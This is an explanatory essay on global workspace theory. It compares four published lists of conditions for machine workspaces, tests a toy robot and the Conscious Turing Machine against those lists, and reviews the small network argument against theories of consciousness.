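# Small systems that meet global workspace conditions without general competence

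## The global workspace and the conditions written for it

Global workspace theory draws on cognitive psychology and neuroscience to explain consciousness. It holds that a mind contains many specialised processes working side by side, and that information becomes conscious when it is selected for a small shared store and sent from there to the other processes. Philosophers and AI researchers have turned this idea into lists of conditions for checking whether a machine has such a store. The lists are so short that a device with only a few parts seems able to meet all the conditions on one list and still do almost nothing.

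Some researchers think a workspace is what makes a system conscious, and to them the device looks like a counterexample. Others expect a workspace to make machines capable across many kinds of task, and the device is a plainer problem for them because it clearly lacks that breadth. How serious the problem is in either case depends on the exact conditions, and the four published lists differ more than one would expect from summaries of the same theory.

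### Modules, competition and broadcast

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in a 1988 book. Its basic units are modules, specialised processes that run in parallel and do most of the mind's work without consciousness. One module might recognise faces, another keep the body balanced, and another retrieve names from memory. The global workspace is a shared store of limited capacity that takes in selected information from the modules and sends it back to them. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) divides the workspace's operation into uptake, processing and broadcast.

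Modules compete for uptake because at any moment they produce far more than the workspace can hold. In Baars's account, their signals differ in strength, and several modules can combine to boost one signal. To stay in the workspace, a content also needs positive signals back from the modules that receive it. Baars added this requirement to explain habituation, in which a steady noise drops out of awareness while the ears still register it. Attention, some of it unconscious, steers the competition, which is why an important signal can break in on a person absorbed in something else. Binocular rivalry is a well-known illustration of the competition. An experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, and the viewer's experience alternates between the two.

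According to global workspace theory, some processing happens only inside the workspace, including assembling the meaning of a compound from its parts. A word that a person sees unconsciously can still make a related word easier to recognise, as *dog* does for *puppy*. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report, citing Baars, that this effect does not appear with compounds such as *potato soup*.

Broadcast means sending the workspace's current content to all, or sufficiently many, modules. Suppose someone is reading when a smell of burning from the next room enters their workspace. Memory can then supply the fact that the oven is on, speech can produce a warning, and motor control can start them walking to the kitchen, although none of these processes detects smells itself. Without a shared workspace, every pair of modules would need a direct connection, so ten modules would need 45 two-way connections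 instead of ten.

### The neuronal version and ignition

Baars thought of the workspace mainly in psychological terms, and located it in a diffuse activating system that runs through the brainstem and thalamus. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, object that this does not separate the level of consciousness (awake, drowsy, comatose) from its content (a red rose, a yellow sun). In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed a more definite version, in which the workspace is a population of neurons with long axons that connects the specialised regions in both directions. These neurons are spread over many areas but are densest in the prefrontal cortex and other association areas.

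The neuronal version also gives a specific account of uptake, which its proponents call ignition. In their simulations, a stimulus first sends a brief wave of excitation up the sensory hierarchy along fast connections, with stronger stimuli producing larger waves. Slower feedback connections then carry activity back down and amplify the inputs that produced the wave. The wave dies out unless it is strong enough to sustain itself, in which case the network abruptly enters a sustained state where the workspace neurons for one content fire together and inhibition silences the rest.

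Recordings from human brains fit this picture fairly well. Mashour and colleagues review many experiments in which brain activity suddenly diverges between trials with and without conscious perception, some 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, add that a stimulus exactly at the threshold of visibility can produce two distinct clusters of responses across trials, as though the brain enters one of two states. Part of this late activity may reflect reporting a stimulus rather than perceiving it, and Mashour and colleagues accept that the question is unsettled.

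Ignition may also be fairly easy to achieve. A 2018 model of the macaque brain, developed largely without reference to the workspace hypothesis, produced ignition once its connections ran in both directions and local inhibition balanced the excitation. Mashour and colleagues count this as evidence for the hypothesis, and it does support the hypothesis as an account of primate cortex. It is also a first hint that ignition doesn't require an unusual mechanism.

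Not every workspace theorist accepts an all-or-nothing threshold. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) contrasts Dehaene's view with Daniel Dennett's idea of "fame in the brain". On Dennett's view, a representation can influence some processes and not others, so it can be more or less famous. Schwitzgebel puts both views in one family because both hold that wide availability makes a content conscious.

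### Two senses of "conscious"

Following Ned Block, philosophers distinguish two meanings of "consciousness". Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or there being something it is like to be in a state. When somebody burns a hand, their ability to say so, remember it and pull away belongs to access consciousness, while the pain they feel belongs to phenomenal consciousness.

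Whether experience can occur outside the workspace is disputed. Many people believe that they constantly have a faint experience of their feet in their shoes, even when they are thinking about something else. Schwitzgebel points out that if they are right, a good deal of experience probably lies outside the workspace, since unattended sensations have little influence on memory or action. The alternative is that the sensation appears only when they check for it.

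Global workspace theory is most clearly a theory of access consciousness, because its central mechanism makes information available. Its proponents often claim that it also explains experience. Dehaene and colleagues, responding to a report of workspace-like representations inside a language model, write that entry into the workspace is what we call being conscious of something, "nothing more, nothing less". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also read the theory as covering both senses, but they propose a weaker link. On their reading, a being with a workspace and no experience is perhaps conceivable, but the laws of our world rule it out. In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen and Kanai (2020) find that a workspace maps more naturally onto access consciousness. They leave phenomenal consciousness as an empirical question whose answer could depend heavily on which measure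 of consciousness is used.

Access consciousness is more closely related to ability than phenomenal consciousness is, because it concerns what a system can use. But a system can make information available to all its modules even if those modules can do very little with it.

### Four lists

The best-known list comes from a 2023 survey by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, who derived indicators for AI systems from several scientific theories of consciousness. A journal version appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, online in 2025 and in print in 2026, and they also reworded the module condition in 2026. The 2023 list has four conditions for global workspace theory. First, the system has several specialised modules that can operate in parallel. Second, it has a workspace of limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck that lets in only part of what the modules produce, and a mechanism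 of selective attention. Third, the content of the workspace is available to all modules. Fourth, the system has state-dependent attention, meaning that what the workspace now holds affects what enters next, so the system can query one module after another during a complex task.

Each condition adds a requirement to the ones before it. A one-way pipeline, in which two sensors feed a narrow channel that feeds a motor, satisfies the first two. The third requires a loop, because information must also flow back to the sensors' own processing. The fourth requires the system's current state to help determine what it attends to next.

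VanRullen and Kanai wrote for engineers who want to build a workspace out of neural networks. Each of their modules has a latent space, an internal code in which a trained network represents the important features of its input. The workspace is a further latent space that learns to translate between the modules' codes. Much of this learning needs no matched examples, because the network can be trained to recover the original after translating it into another code and back. An attention mechanism selects which module connects to the workspace. The workspace then copies that module's content and immediately translates it into the codes of all the other modules.

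Juliani, Kanai and Sasai (2022) give the third list in *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace*. They wanted to know whether a neural network that other researchers had designed for unrelated purposes would count as a workspace, so they derived four criteria from the work of Baars and Dehaene. A workspace must interact with a set of modules that can change over time, attend selectively to those modules, maintain information, and manipulate it.

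Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compared these three lists, found fault with each, and proposed their own. If the theory is true, a system is phenomenally conscious if and only if it meets four conditions. It has parallel modules. Their representations compete to pass through a bottleneck into a workspace, and both the modules and the current state of the workspace influence the outcome. The workspace maintains and manipulates what enters, partly to make it more coherent. It then broadcasts the results to enough modules.

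| | Butlin, Long and colleagues | VanRullen and Kanai | Juliani and colleagues | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | Several, able to run in parallel | Two or more, each with its own learned code | A set that can change over time | A set that runs in parallel |
| Capacity | Limited store | Store much smaller than the modules' codes added together | No stated limit | Bottleneck at entry, store of any size |
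| Attention | Selective and state-dependent | Selective, with top-down control where the store represents a task | Selective, at entry and at broadcast | Bottom-up and top-down |
| Broadcast | To all modules | To all other modules | To relevant modules | To sufficiently many modules |
| Processing in the store | Amount unclear | Translation between codes | Maintenance and manipulation | Maintenance, manipulation and greater coherence |

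### Where the lists disagree

Capacity is the most confusing of the differences, partly because two separate limits go under one name. Write *w* for the capacity of the workspace and *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ for the capacities of the *n* modules that feed it. Butlin, Long and colleagues require only that

*w* < *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ.

This inequality is weak. Two modules that each produce one bit and a store that holds one bit satisfy it. VanRullen and Kanai also describe a limit, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are not quite right that the other two lists impose none. VanRullen and Kanai's workspace is about as large as each single module's code, or somewhat larger, but "much lower than their sum", and they call this a bottleneck. With two modules of equal size, the store would be at least about half the sum, which is hardly "much lower". They allow a system with two modules, but the workspace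 becomes a real bottleneck only when there are several more.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject a cap on the size of the store. They imagine a person whose working memory grows from seven items to ten thousand, and judge that this person would still be conscious, and of vastly more. Their second condition still requires a bottleneck, which is consistent because it limits what enters the store at one time rather than how much the store holds. In an AI agent that they sketch, a selection function passes on at most 50 items each time it runs, but the size of the store that receives them is not fixed. The thought experiment is reasonably persuasive about consciousness, but it leaves open whether the person with ten thousand items would think better or worse than before. On that question, Butlin, Long and colleagues argue that a narrow store forces a learning system to find compact representations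 that several modules can use. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a system with a very large workspace could have such representations too. That is true, but such a system would be under no pressure to learn them.

Accounts differ on whether the workspace must broadcast to all modules. The 2023 list requires this, so a robot with a camera, an arm and a microphone would fail if the microphone's software could send to the workspace but received nothing from it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find that implausible, since adding a one-way module to a conscious being would surely not end its consciousness. They instead require broadcast to "sufficiently many" modules, without giving a number. Juliani and colleagues speak of broadcast to a set of relevant modules.

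VanRullen and Kanai keep the word "all" but separate availability from use. When their system recognises a tiger, the workspace immediately contains the word for it and a plan for running away, each in the code used by the corresponding module. The system speaks or runs only if that module is connected to the workspace at that moment. This distinction matters when someone reports that a system "broadcasts", because a system can pass a test for availability but fail a test for use.

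Attention can work from the bottom up, when the strongest signal wins, or from the top down, when the system's current state favours one signal over another. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require top-down attention, as do Butlin, Long and colleagues. VanRullen and Kanai describe both kinds. In their design, the workspace emits a query, each module emits a key, and a module connects to the workspace when its key matches the query. An exceptionally strong or surprising input carries a "master key" that matches every query. But the query depends on the workspace holding a representation of the current task, which they treat as optional. Juliani and colleagues want selection to depend on what the modules contain, but do not specify that it must also depend on what the workspace contains. A device that always admits the strongest signal might therefore meet the attention condition on one list and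 fail it on another. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that their intuitions are weaker here than elsewhere, and that a reasonable person could drop top-down attention from their list.

The lists also differ on what must happen to information once it enters the workspace. VanRullen and Kanai require only translation. Juliani and colleagues think a store that merely holds information has only part of what a workspace needs, since human working memory also transforms its contents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further and want the workspace to improve coherence, both among the contents of one moment and between one moment and the next. It is unclear how much processing Butlin, Long and colleagues have in mind. Their fourth condition mentions querying modules in succession "to perform complex tasks", the only phrase in the four lists that directly concerns ability. A very small device can meet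 this condition if two queries in a row count as a complex task, but not if a complex task is something like planning a journey, because the condition then requires a good deal of competence.

Two requirements appear on only one list, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject both. The first is that the workspace connects to changing sets of modules. They imagine a conscious system whose modules all become permanently connected, with some connections idle at any given time, and see no reason why its experience should end when the last connection is made. The second is that the workspace has learned to translate between codes. They point out that it is not clear anyone has trained the human workspace to do this. This second objection is a little unfair, since VanRullen and Kanai offered a route to building one kind of workspace and said there might be others.

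None of the four lists requires ignition in the strict sense of a sudden, self-sustaining jump, although it is important in the neuroscience. Juliani and colleagues use the word loosely, for the selective reading of information into the workspace. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that coherent action and efficient information processing do not plausibly depend on ignition in the strict sense. Leaving it out reflects a general preference for describing a workspace by what it does with information rather than by how neurons do it, which allows machines to qualify, including simple ones.

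### What the lists leave open

None of the four lists settles how many modules a workspace needs. VanRullen and Kanai come closest, with a minimum of two, but they list the question among the open problems at the end of their article: "When does bimodal, trimodal, multimodal integration become a 'global workspace'?" For comparison, the 1998 neuronal model has five main kinds of module in the human brain, for perception, long-term memory, evaluation, attention and movement, and each is itself a very large system.

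That points to a second gap, which is how complex each module must be. A visual system that recognises thousands of objects is a specialised process, but so is a light sensor with a threshold. Butlin, Long and colleagues ask that modules be specialised and able to run in parallel, and the sensor is both. Only VanRullen and Kanai say much about the inside of a module. They require a learned code of "high-level conceptual representations", which would exclude the sensor. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remove this sort of detail from their own list because they consider it too specific to present-day neural networks.

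Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the richness of the contents at greater length, but do not make it a condition. Several philosophers think that phenomenal consciousness requires fine-grained perceptual detail, the kind that separates seeing a face in a mirror from knowing that one's eyebrows are raised. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini decide against this requirement by imagining a person who loses all visual experience and keeps only the vaguer awareness that goes with concepts and judgements, such as the feeling of knowing a name. They think this person would still be conscious, and they are probably right. But human concepts are rich in another way, because they are connected to thousands of others, so the example does not show that a store that can hold only "left" and "right" would be rich enough for consciousness.

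The purposes of the lists help explain these omissions. Butlin, Long and colleagues wanted indicators of phenomenal consciousness, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wanted its necessary and sufficient conditions. The other two lists are meant to identify a faithful implementation of the theory. Nobody drew up a list to predict how many things a system can do, and none of the lists includes a minimum score on any task. VanRullen and Kanai write that the choice of modules determines what the whole system can do and the range of tasks it may perform, but "does not affect the remaining principles".

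### Competence as a separate question

Open-ended competence is the ability to handle many kinds of task, including new ones that the system was not specifically built or trained for. It comes in degrees and differs from skill. A chess program that beats every human player has great skill but almost no open-ended competence.

Measuring general competence takes at least two numbers. The first is range, the number of different kinds of task the system performs above some agreed standard. Ten versions of one puzzle should count once. The second is transfer, how much learning one task helps the system do another. A researcher holds some kinds of task back until the test, then compares the system with an untrained copy that receives the same instructions and the same amount of practice. The difference between their scores measures the contribution of earlier learning. Without this second number,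 a long list of abilities is weak evidence, because a programmer can always add another hand-written routine. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar complaint about early workspace programs, whose narrow abilities nobody could extend without significant changes to the architecture.

There are credible reasons to expect a workspace to make a system more capable. Dehaene and colleagues say conscious access evolved so that separate processors could share their expertise and "flexibly assemble to perform novel tasks". VanRullen and Kanai predict that a workspace would improve every module connected to it, make the system more robust to unfamiliar inputs, and allow it to apply one module's abilities to another module's representations. They add that with enough diverse modules, the possible combinations are virtually limitless. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues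 (2026) hold that consciousness and intelligence are independent in principle, but that the indicators of consciousness overlap closely with the architectural features that general intelligence needs.

That argument depends heavily on the qualification that there are enough diverse modules. A workspace amplifies what its modules can do, so it adds very little when it has only two trivial ones. Overlap between two sets of features is also compatible with several relations between a workspace and competence, and everyday terms like "needing" or "giving rise to" tend to blur them.

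Suppose someone wants a room bright enough to read in at night. A light source is necessary. Switching on a good reading lamp is sufficient but not necessary, since a few candles would also work. Pale walls contribute by making the room brighter, but only when there is a light, so they are neither necessary nor sufficient.

Different evidence is needed to test whether a workspace is sufficient for open-ended competence, necessary for it, or only contributes to it. A single system that has a workspace but lacks open-ended competence would show that a workspace isn't sufficient. A highly competent system without a workspace would show that it isn't necessary. Neither example would show that a workspace contributes nothing. To test that, a researcher has to compare the same system with and without its workspace, usually by ablation, which means removing or disabling a part to see what stops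 working.

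## A workspace built from a handful of units

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini raise an objection to their own conditions by describing a system of five neurons. Two are sensory neurons that respond to different inputs, and each serves as a perceptual module. Both feed a two-neuron workspace, in which one neuron controls ignition and the other handles processing. The processing neuron sends its output back to the two sensory neurons and to a fifth neuron, which moves a robotic limb. The system needs only six connections. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it might come close to meeting their four conditions, and that a few more neurons might be enough to meet them.

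The description doesn't specify what the extra neurons would do, but two things are clearly missing. Suppose each neuron is either on or off. The ignition neuron then fires in the same way whichever sensory neuron triggers it, so the workspace registers that a sensory neuron fired but not which one. A second processing neuron would fix this, provided each processing neuron also had a direct connection from its own sensory neuron. The sensory neurons also don't really compete, because nothing in the description lets one suppress the other. Two inhibitory connections would make them compete. Six neurons would therefore nearly meet the conditions for a global workspace, and the main remaining difficulty is the requirement that the workspace make its contents more coherent.

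Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) give a sparser example in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*. They checked 13 theories against four criteria, one of which is whether a theory implies that networks of fewer than ten neurons are conscious. Their example for global workspace theory has two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace, where activity can travel in loops. They don't give the number of neurons in the workspace or draw its wiring. The article also reproduces a six-neuron network that Wilson published in 2003 to explain binocular rivalry. Doerig and colleagues say this network models rivalry, not consciousness, but it suggests that competition between two contents requires very few neurons.

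Neither minimal workspace comes with firing rules, so nobody can run either one as described. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, contrasts this with integrated information theory, a rival that ties consciousness to a system's internal causal structure. Supporters of that theory routinely work through networks of three to six units with explicit rules. Workspace theorists have mostly built simplified brain models to reproduce particular findings, such as ignition, and have not tried to find the minimum that would count as a workspace.

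One small program with published code tests a different theory. Open Philanthropy (2017) released the Python program, written by Buck Shlegeris, as a follow-up to Luke Muehlhauser's report on consciousness. It stores colours as numbers from 0 to 255 and answers questions about them with a theorem prover. The prover can access the differences between colours but not the numbers themselves. The program can report that the first colour was more like the second than the third, but when asked whether the fourth colour was number 20, it answers "I don't know". Shlegeris and Muehlhauser wanted to imitate the human sense that colours are indescribable, as an illusionist might explain it (illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist). The program would fail as a workspace because a single reasoning system reads a single memory and no modules compete.

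### A lamp, a bumper and a battery

The following program is an illustration, not a published system. It controls a small wheeled robot and has three modules, for light, touch and battery. At each step, every module reads its sensor and outputs its symbol ("dark", "bump" or "low") with a strength between 0 and 1. The program multiplies each strength by a weight, and the symbol with the highest product fills the workspace's only slot, replacing whatever was there. If all the strengths are zero, the slot empties. Ties go to light first, then touch.

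All the weights are 1, except that the battery's weight is 4 while the slot holds "dark", because the robot has just switched on a lamp that uses power. The program also has one rule for combining contents. If "bump" wins straight after "dark", the program writes "obstacle" in the slot instead of "bump".

The program then broadcasts the slot's content to all three modules, and the content determines what happens to each module's single on/off flag.

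| Content of the slot | Light module | Touch module | Battery module |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dark" | Lamp on | No change | No change |
| "bump" | No change | Reverse on | No change |
| "low" | Lamp off | Reverse off | Power saving on |
| "obstacle" | Lamp on | Reverse on | Power saving off |

Suppose the robot starts in a dark room, touching a wall, with an empty slot and every flag off. In step 1, "dark" has a strength of 0.6 and beats "bump" at 0.5 and "low" at 0.2. The broadcast switches on the lamp, and the light module's signal falls to 0.1. In step 2, the slot still holds "dark", so the battery signal's 0.2 counts as 0.8 and "low" wins. Without the weighting, "bump" would have won. If the battery were fresher and its signal were 0.1, the weighted strength would be only 0.4, so "bump" would win and the program would write "obstacle".

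The broadcast of "low" then switches the lamp off, the room goes dark, and "dark" wins step 3 as it won step 1. The robot stays against the wall, flashing its lamp, and "bump" never wins. Eventually the battery's own signal rises above 0.6, after which "low" wins every time and the robot sits in the dark.

### The program against the four lists

The program does well on the two lists written about consciousness and worse on the two written to identify an implementation of the theory.

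| List | Meets | Disputable | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butlin and colleagues | Parallel modules; limited store with selective attention; broadcast to all | State-dependent attention for "complex tasks" | None |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Parallel modules; bottleneck with bottom-up and top-down attention; broadcast to enough modules | Maintenance and manipulation that improve coherence | None |
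| Juliani and colleagues | Manipulation | Selective attention; maintenance | Changing set of modules |
| VanRullen and Kanai | Attention among competing inputs | Copying and immediate broadcast | Learned code in each module; trained translation |

The capacity condition from Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) is easy to check. If the sensors report strengths in tenths, each module has 11 possible signals, or about 3.5 bits. Together the three modules produce about 10.4 bits, while a slot with five possible values holds only about 2.3 bits. State-dependent attention is harder to judge. Step 2 has the mechanism, since the content "dark" lets the battery signal in, and the weighting works as a query about whether there is power for the lamp. But looking at the light and then the battery hardly counts as a complex task.

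Whether the program meets Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's condition depends on the "obstacle" rule. The rule combines the contents of two successive moments into one interpretation, which slightly improves coherence over time. Coherence within a single moment is guaranteed because the slot holds only one symbol. Anyone who thinks the workspace must contribute substantially to coherence will say that the program fails the condition, but the condition sets no minimum contribution.

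Juliani and colleagues call for selection both at entry and at broadcast, but the program selects only at entry. It also keeps a content for just one step unless the same symbol wins again. This is long enough for the "obstacle" rule to work but provides little memory. On VanRullen and Kanai's list, the program fails the two conditions about learning because nobody trained any part of it. Whether it meets their broadcast condition is disputable, because the content reaches every module immediately but as the same symbol, not in each module's own code.

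A looser description of the theory would remove most of these doubts. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a "pure" version, on which consciousness emerges wherever processes compete for access to a workspace and the system shares data coherently and widely. This version sets no minimum size and requires no particular ability. The program broadcasts to all three of its modules, so it can fail only if "widely" means to more than three.

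### Forty states

The slot has five possible values and the three flags have eight settings, which gives 5 × 8 = 40 internal states. The rules can produce only 18 of these, since, for example, the slot never holds "low" while the lamp is on. With strengths in tenths, there are 11³ = 1,331 combinations of signals at each step. A table with 40 × 1,331 = 53,240 rows therefore lists the next state for every situation the program could face. The table does not change with experience, so the program cannot learn a symbol for a fourth sensor or a new response to an existing symbol.

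In principle, any digital computer with limited memory has a finite table, but a laptop's would be far too large to write out. The robot's table fits in a spreadsheet, and a patient reader could use it to check exactly what the robot can do.

A second robot could look up each next state in the table's 53,240 rows and behave exactly like the first, without parallel modules or competition between them. Albantakis notes that on a purely functional reading of the theory, even a giant lookup table could implement a workspace, and asks what behaviour would show that it did. The published lists mostly avoid this problem because their conditions concern a system's internal organisation. The second robot therefore fails the first condition, even though it behaves identically.

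### The Conscious Turing Machine

The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum (2022) specify a workspace in much more detail in *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*. They define the Conscious Turing Machine by seven components: a short-term memory, a set of processors that make up the long-term memory, a tree that carries information up, another that carries it down, links between processors, inputs, and outputs. The short-term memory is the workspace. It holds exactly one "chunk", which contains a short message, the address of the processor that sent it, the time, and numbers for its importance and mood. The messages are in an inner language called Brainish, which can combine sights, sounds, sensations and thoughts.

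At each clock tick, every processor submits a chunk at the bottom of a binary tree. When two chunks with strengths *a* and *b* meet, the first wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). The winner moves up a level with the combined strength of both.

The robot's signals from step 1 show how this works, with an idle fourth processor of strength 0 to fill out the tree. "Dark" beats "bump" with probability 0.6/1.1 and moves up with a combined strength of 1.1. On the other side, "low" is certain to beat the idle processor and moves up with 0.2. The chunk from the first pair then wins the final with probability 1.1/1.3. The overall chance for "dark" is therefore

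(0.6/1.1) × (1.1/1.3) = 0.6/1.3 ≈ 46%,

compared with 38% for "bump" and 15% for "low". Blum and Blum prove the general result: when strengths add up in this way, a chunk's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the total. Its position in the tree makes no difference.

In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness*, Blum and Blum (2020) first described the machine with a deterministic competition and then added the random one. In *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, Blum and Blum (2024) prefer the random competition because, if the strongest chunk always won, even a slightly weaker one would never get in. The lamp robot has this fault, since "bump" at 0.5 keeps losing to "dark" at 0.6.

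Once a chunk reaches the short-term memory, the machine broadcasts it to every processor, which receives it one tick later. The machine is then, by definition, "consciously aware" of the chunk. The broadcast can affect the next competition only indirectly, when processors change the strengths they submit. The short-term memory itself does no processing. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* calls it "merely a buffer and broadcasting station". The Conscious Turing Machine therefore seems to fail the two lists that require a workspace to manipulate its contents, a condition the lamp robot arguably meets.

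### How few processors the definition allows

The 2022 definition rules out a tiny version because it requires more than ten million "powerful" processors. The 2024 version makes the number a parameter, which the Blums set to 2²⁴, or about 17 million, to roughly match the number of columns in the human cortex. A tree of height *h* has 2ʰ leaves, one for each processor, so a height of 1 gives two processors and a height of 2 gives four. The store, the competition and the broadcast still work at these sizes, and the theorem about winning still holds. A small machine is also faster. At ten ticks a second, a chunk takes 2.4 seconds to climb the full tree and 0.2 seconds to climb one with four leaves.

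A small machine has one less reason to have a workspace. Processors in the Conscious Turing Machine can form direct links, which let them communicate without using the short-term memory. The Blums start the machine with no links, partly because linking every pair of its 2²⁴ processors would take an infeasible number. Four processors would need only six links to connect every pair. The lamp robot's three processors would need three, the same number of connections as a shared workspace needs.

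The definition is stricter about processors, each of which must be a random-access machine, in effect a small general-purpose computer with its own memory. Each processor stores the chunks it submits and receives, and runs a learning algorithm. The algorithm raises the strength a processor gives its future chunks if its chunk loses to a less valuable one, and lowers it if its chunk beats a more valuable one. The robot's modules have no such memory and don't learn. Adding both would take the robot well past 40 states, but it would still have only three sensors to learn from.

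The most demanding requirements concern what the Blums call the "feeling of consciousness", which they distinguish from conscious awareness. They attribute this feeling largely to Brainish and to special processors. One models the machine and its surroundings, and others handle inner speech, inner vision and inner sensation. The Blums also mention "a minimal (general) ability to think and make plans", but do not develop the idea. These requirements would exclude the lamp robot, and probably any machine with two simple processors. But conscious awareness, as the Blums define it, requires only that all processors receive the broadcast. The requirements for the feeling are also the least finished part of the theory. Albantakis notes that Brainish still needs to be worked out and that the Blums leave the exact nature of the feeling unspecified.

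In practice, the Blums accept a version with few processors. Both belong to the team that built *CTM-AI* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a working system that typically has fewer than ten active processors. At that size, the team replaces the tree with a single random draw among all the chunks. A higher score still improves a chunk's chances, but no longer in proportion to its score. The processors themselves are not small, because they include large language models, models that handle images and sound, and tools such as web search.

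## The argument that small workspaces are not conscious

Most people would say that the lamp robot is not conscious. If they are right, and the robot has a global workspace, then a global workspace is not enough to make a system conscious. Neuroscientists and philosophers have used versions of this argument against many theories of consciousness, including workspace theory.

### The small network argument

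Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) named the argument in *Consciousness & the small network argument*. They listed brain processes that scientists had proposed as explanations of consciousness, and looked for a very small network that had each one. Two neurons connected to each other are enough for recurrent processing, and three can fire in synchrony. Winner-take-all competition, which resembles the competition to enter a workspace, takes about seven neurons: three for input, three that compete and are connected to all the input neurons, and perhaps one that controls vigilance. Such a network can also learn. For theories based on a loop between perception and action, the example was a thermostat with one neuron to sense the temperature and another to switch the heater.

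Herzog and colleagues considered the usual suggestions for what these networks might lack, such as attention, cognition and size. Attention adds very little, since one extra input from a second small group of neurons can supply it. Cognition doesn't seem to help either, because a basic calculator beats most people at finding the square root of 2 and is presumably not conscious. On size, they imagined ten billion neurons in a row, each connected only to its two neighbours, and saw no obvious reason why this row should be a better candidate for consciousness than a row of three.

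Complexity took them more work. In 1998 Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman had proposed a measure that looks for a cluster of neurons with weak connections to everything else and a large repertoire of internal states. Herzog and colleagues met this standard with nine neurons in three groups of three. They described each neuron's state by *p* bits, which gives it 2ᵖ possible states. The three neurons in a group agree on the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in 50, and so on, halving the time at each step. The total is

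100 + 50 + 25 + … + 200/2ᵖ = 200 × (1 − 1/2ᵖ) milliseconds,

which stays below 200 however large *p* is. Nine neurons can therefore have as rich a repertoire as anyone asks for. The example is slightly unfair, because a neuron with a million distinguishable states, voting faster and faster, is no longer a simple part. It does show that a threshold on this measure wouldn't exclude networks with few neurons.

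Herzog and colleagues thought that recurrence, attention and complexity were each probably necessary for consciousness but that something more was needed, and they offered their argument as a benchmark for future theories. They mentioned workspace theory only in passing, as something that two theorists had combined with their own account of perception and action.

### From benchmark to criterion

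Thirteen years later, Doerig and colleagues, again including Herzog, made the argument one of their four criteria and applied it directly to workspace theory. They argued that it leaves theorists with two unwelcome options. A theorist who says the small network is not conscious admits that the proposed mechanism isn't sufficient, and whatever is added to repair the theory may matter more than the mechanism. If the theorist instead says the network is conscious, they have to draw a line between conscious and unconscious systems. Doerig and colleagues consider any such line arbitrary because experiments on people can't show where it falls among small networks.

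They added a "large network argument". A human brain has more than ten billion neurons, and they estimate that billions of its subsystems have a workspace architecture. If a handful of neurons is enough for consciousness, it is hard to explain why a person seems to have one stream of experience rather than billions. Doerig and colleagues say that even the immune system, which nobody supposes is conscious, could count as having a workspace with broadcasting.

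Workspace theory does well on their other criteria, and they don't think failing one is a reason to discard a theory. But they suspect that a theory changed to exclude small networks tends to become too vague, or too specific to humans, to determine which other systems are conscious. Higher-order theories, for example, hold that a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about being in that state. If "thought" means any second stage of processing, then every two-stage computer program is conscious. If it means human thinking, the theory doesn't make clear which other systems could be conscious.

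The journal published many commentaries, and according to *Comparing theories of consciousness*, the commentators generally agreed that the field has too many theories but disagreed about the criteria for choosing among them. *Criteria for empirical theories of consciousness should focus on the explanatory power of mechanisms* (2021) objects that most of the criteria concern whether two systems function alike, whereas empirical theories are about mechanisms. The neuroscientist Lionel Naccache, who has contributed to the neuronal version of workspace theory since 2001, was friendlier. In *Hard but so valuable to define hard criteria for empirical theories* (2020), he was pleased with how well that version did and proposed a way for it to answer the small network argument.

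Grossberg's theory, which ties consciousness to resonance between groups of neurons, was the source of the seven-neuron example. Grossberg (2021) replied that "all conscious states are resonant states, but not conversely". If resonance is only a necessary condition for consciousness, a small unconscious network that resonates is not a counterexample. Herzog and colleagues had acknowledged in a 2007 footnote that Grossberg did not assert the converse. Workspace theorists can give the same reply only if they stop saying that entry into the workspace makes information conscious.

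### Three premises

The philosopher Henry Shevlin set out the reasoning more formally in *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*. A trivial realisation is a simple system that implements a mechanism that is sufficient, according to a theory, for a phenomenon such as consciousness, yet seems to lack that phenomenon. The argument has three premises.

1. According to some theory, any system that implements a certain mechanism has conscious states.
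2. It is possible to build or design a simple system that implements the mechanism.
3. That simple system is not conscious.

It follows that the mechanism is not sufficient for consciousness and that the theory is false. The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the theory has to reject one of the premises.

Shevlin aims the argument at what he calls cognitive theories, which identify consciousness with a particular kind of information processing. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on poorly understood biology can reasonably decline to judge whether a robot is conscious. But a workspace theorist has already specified the process that matters, and so has little reason to remain agnostic once the robot's design is known.

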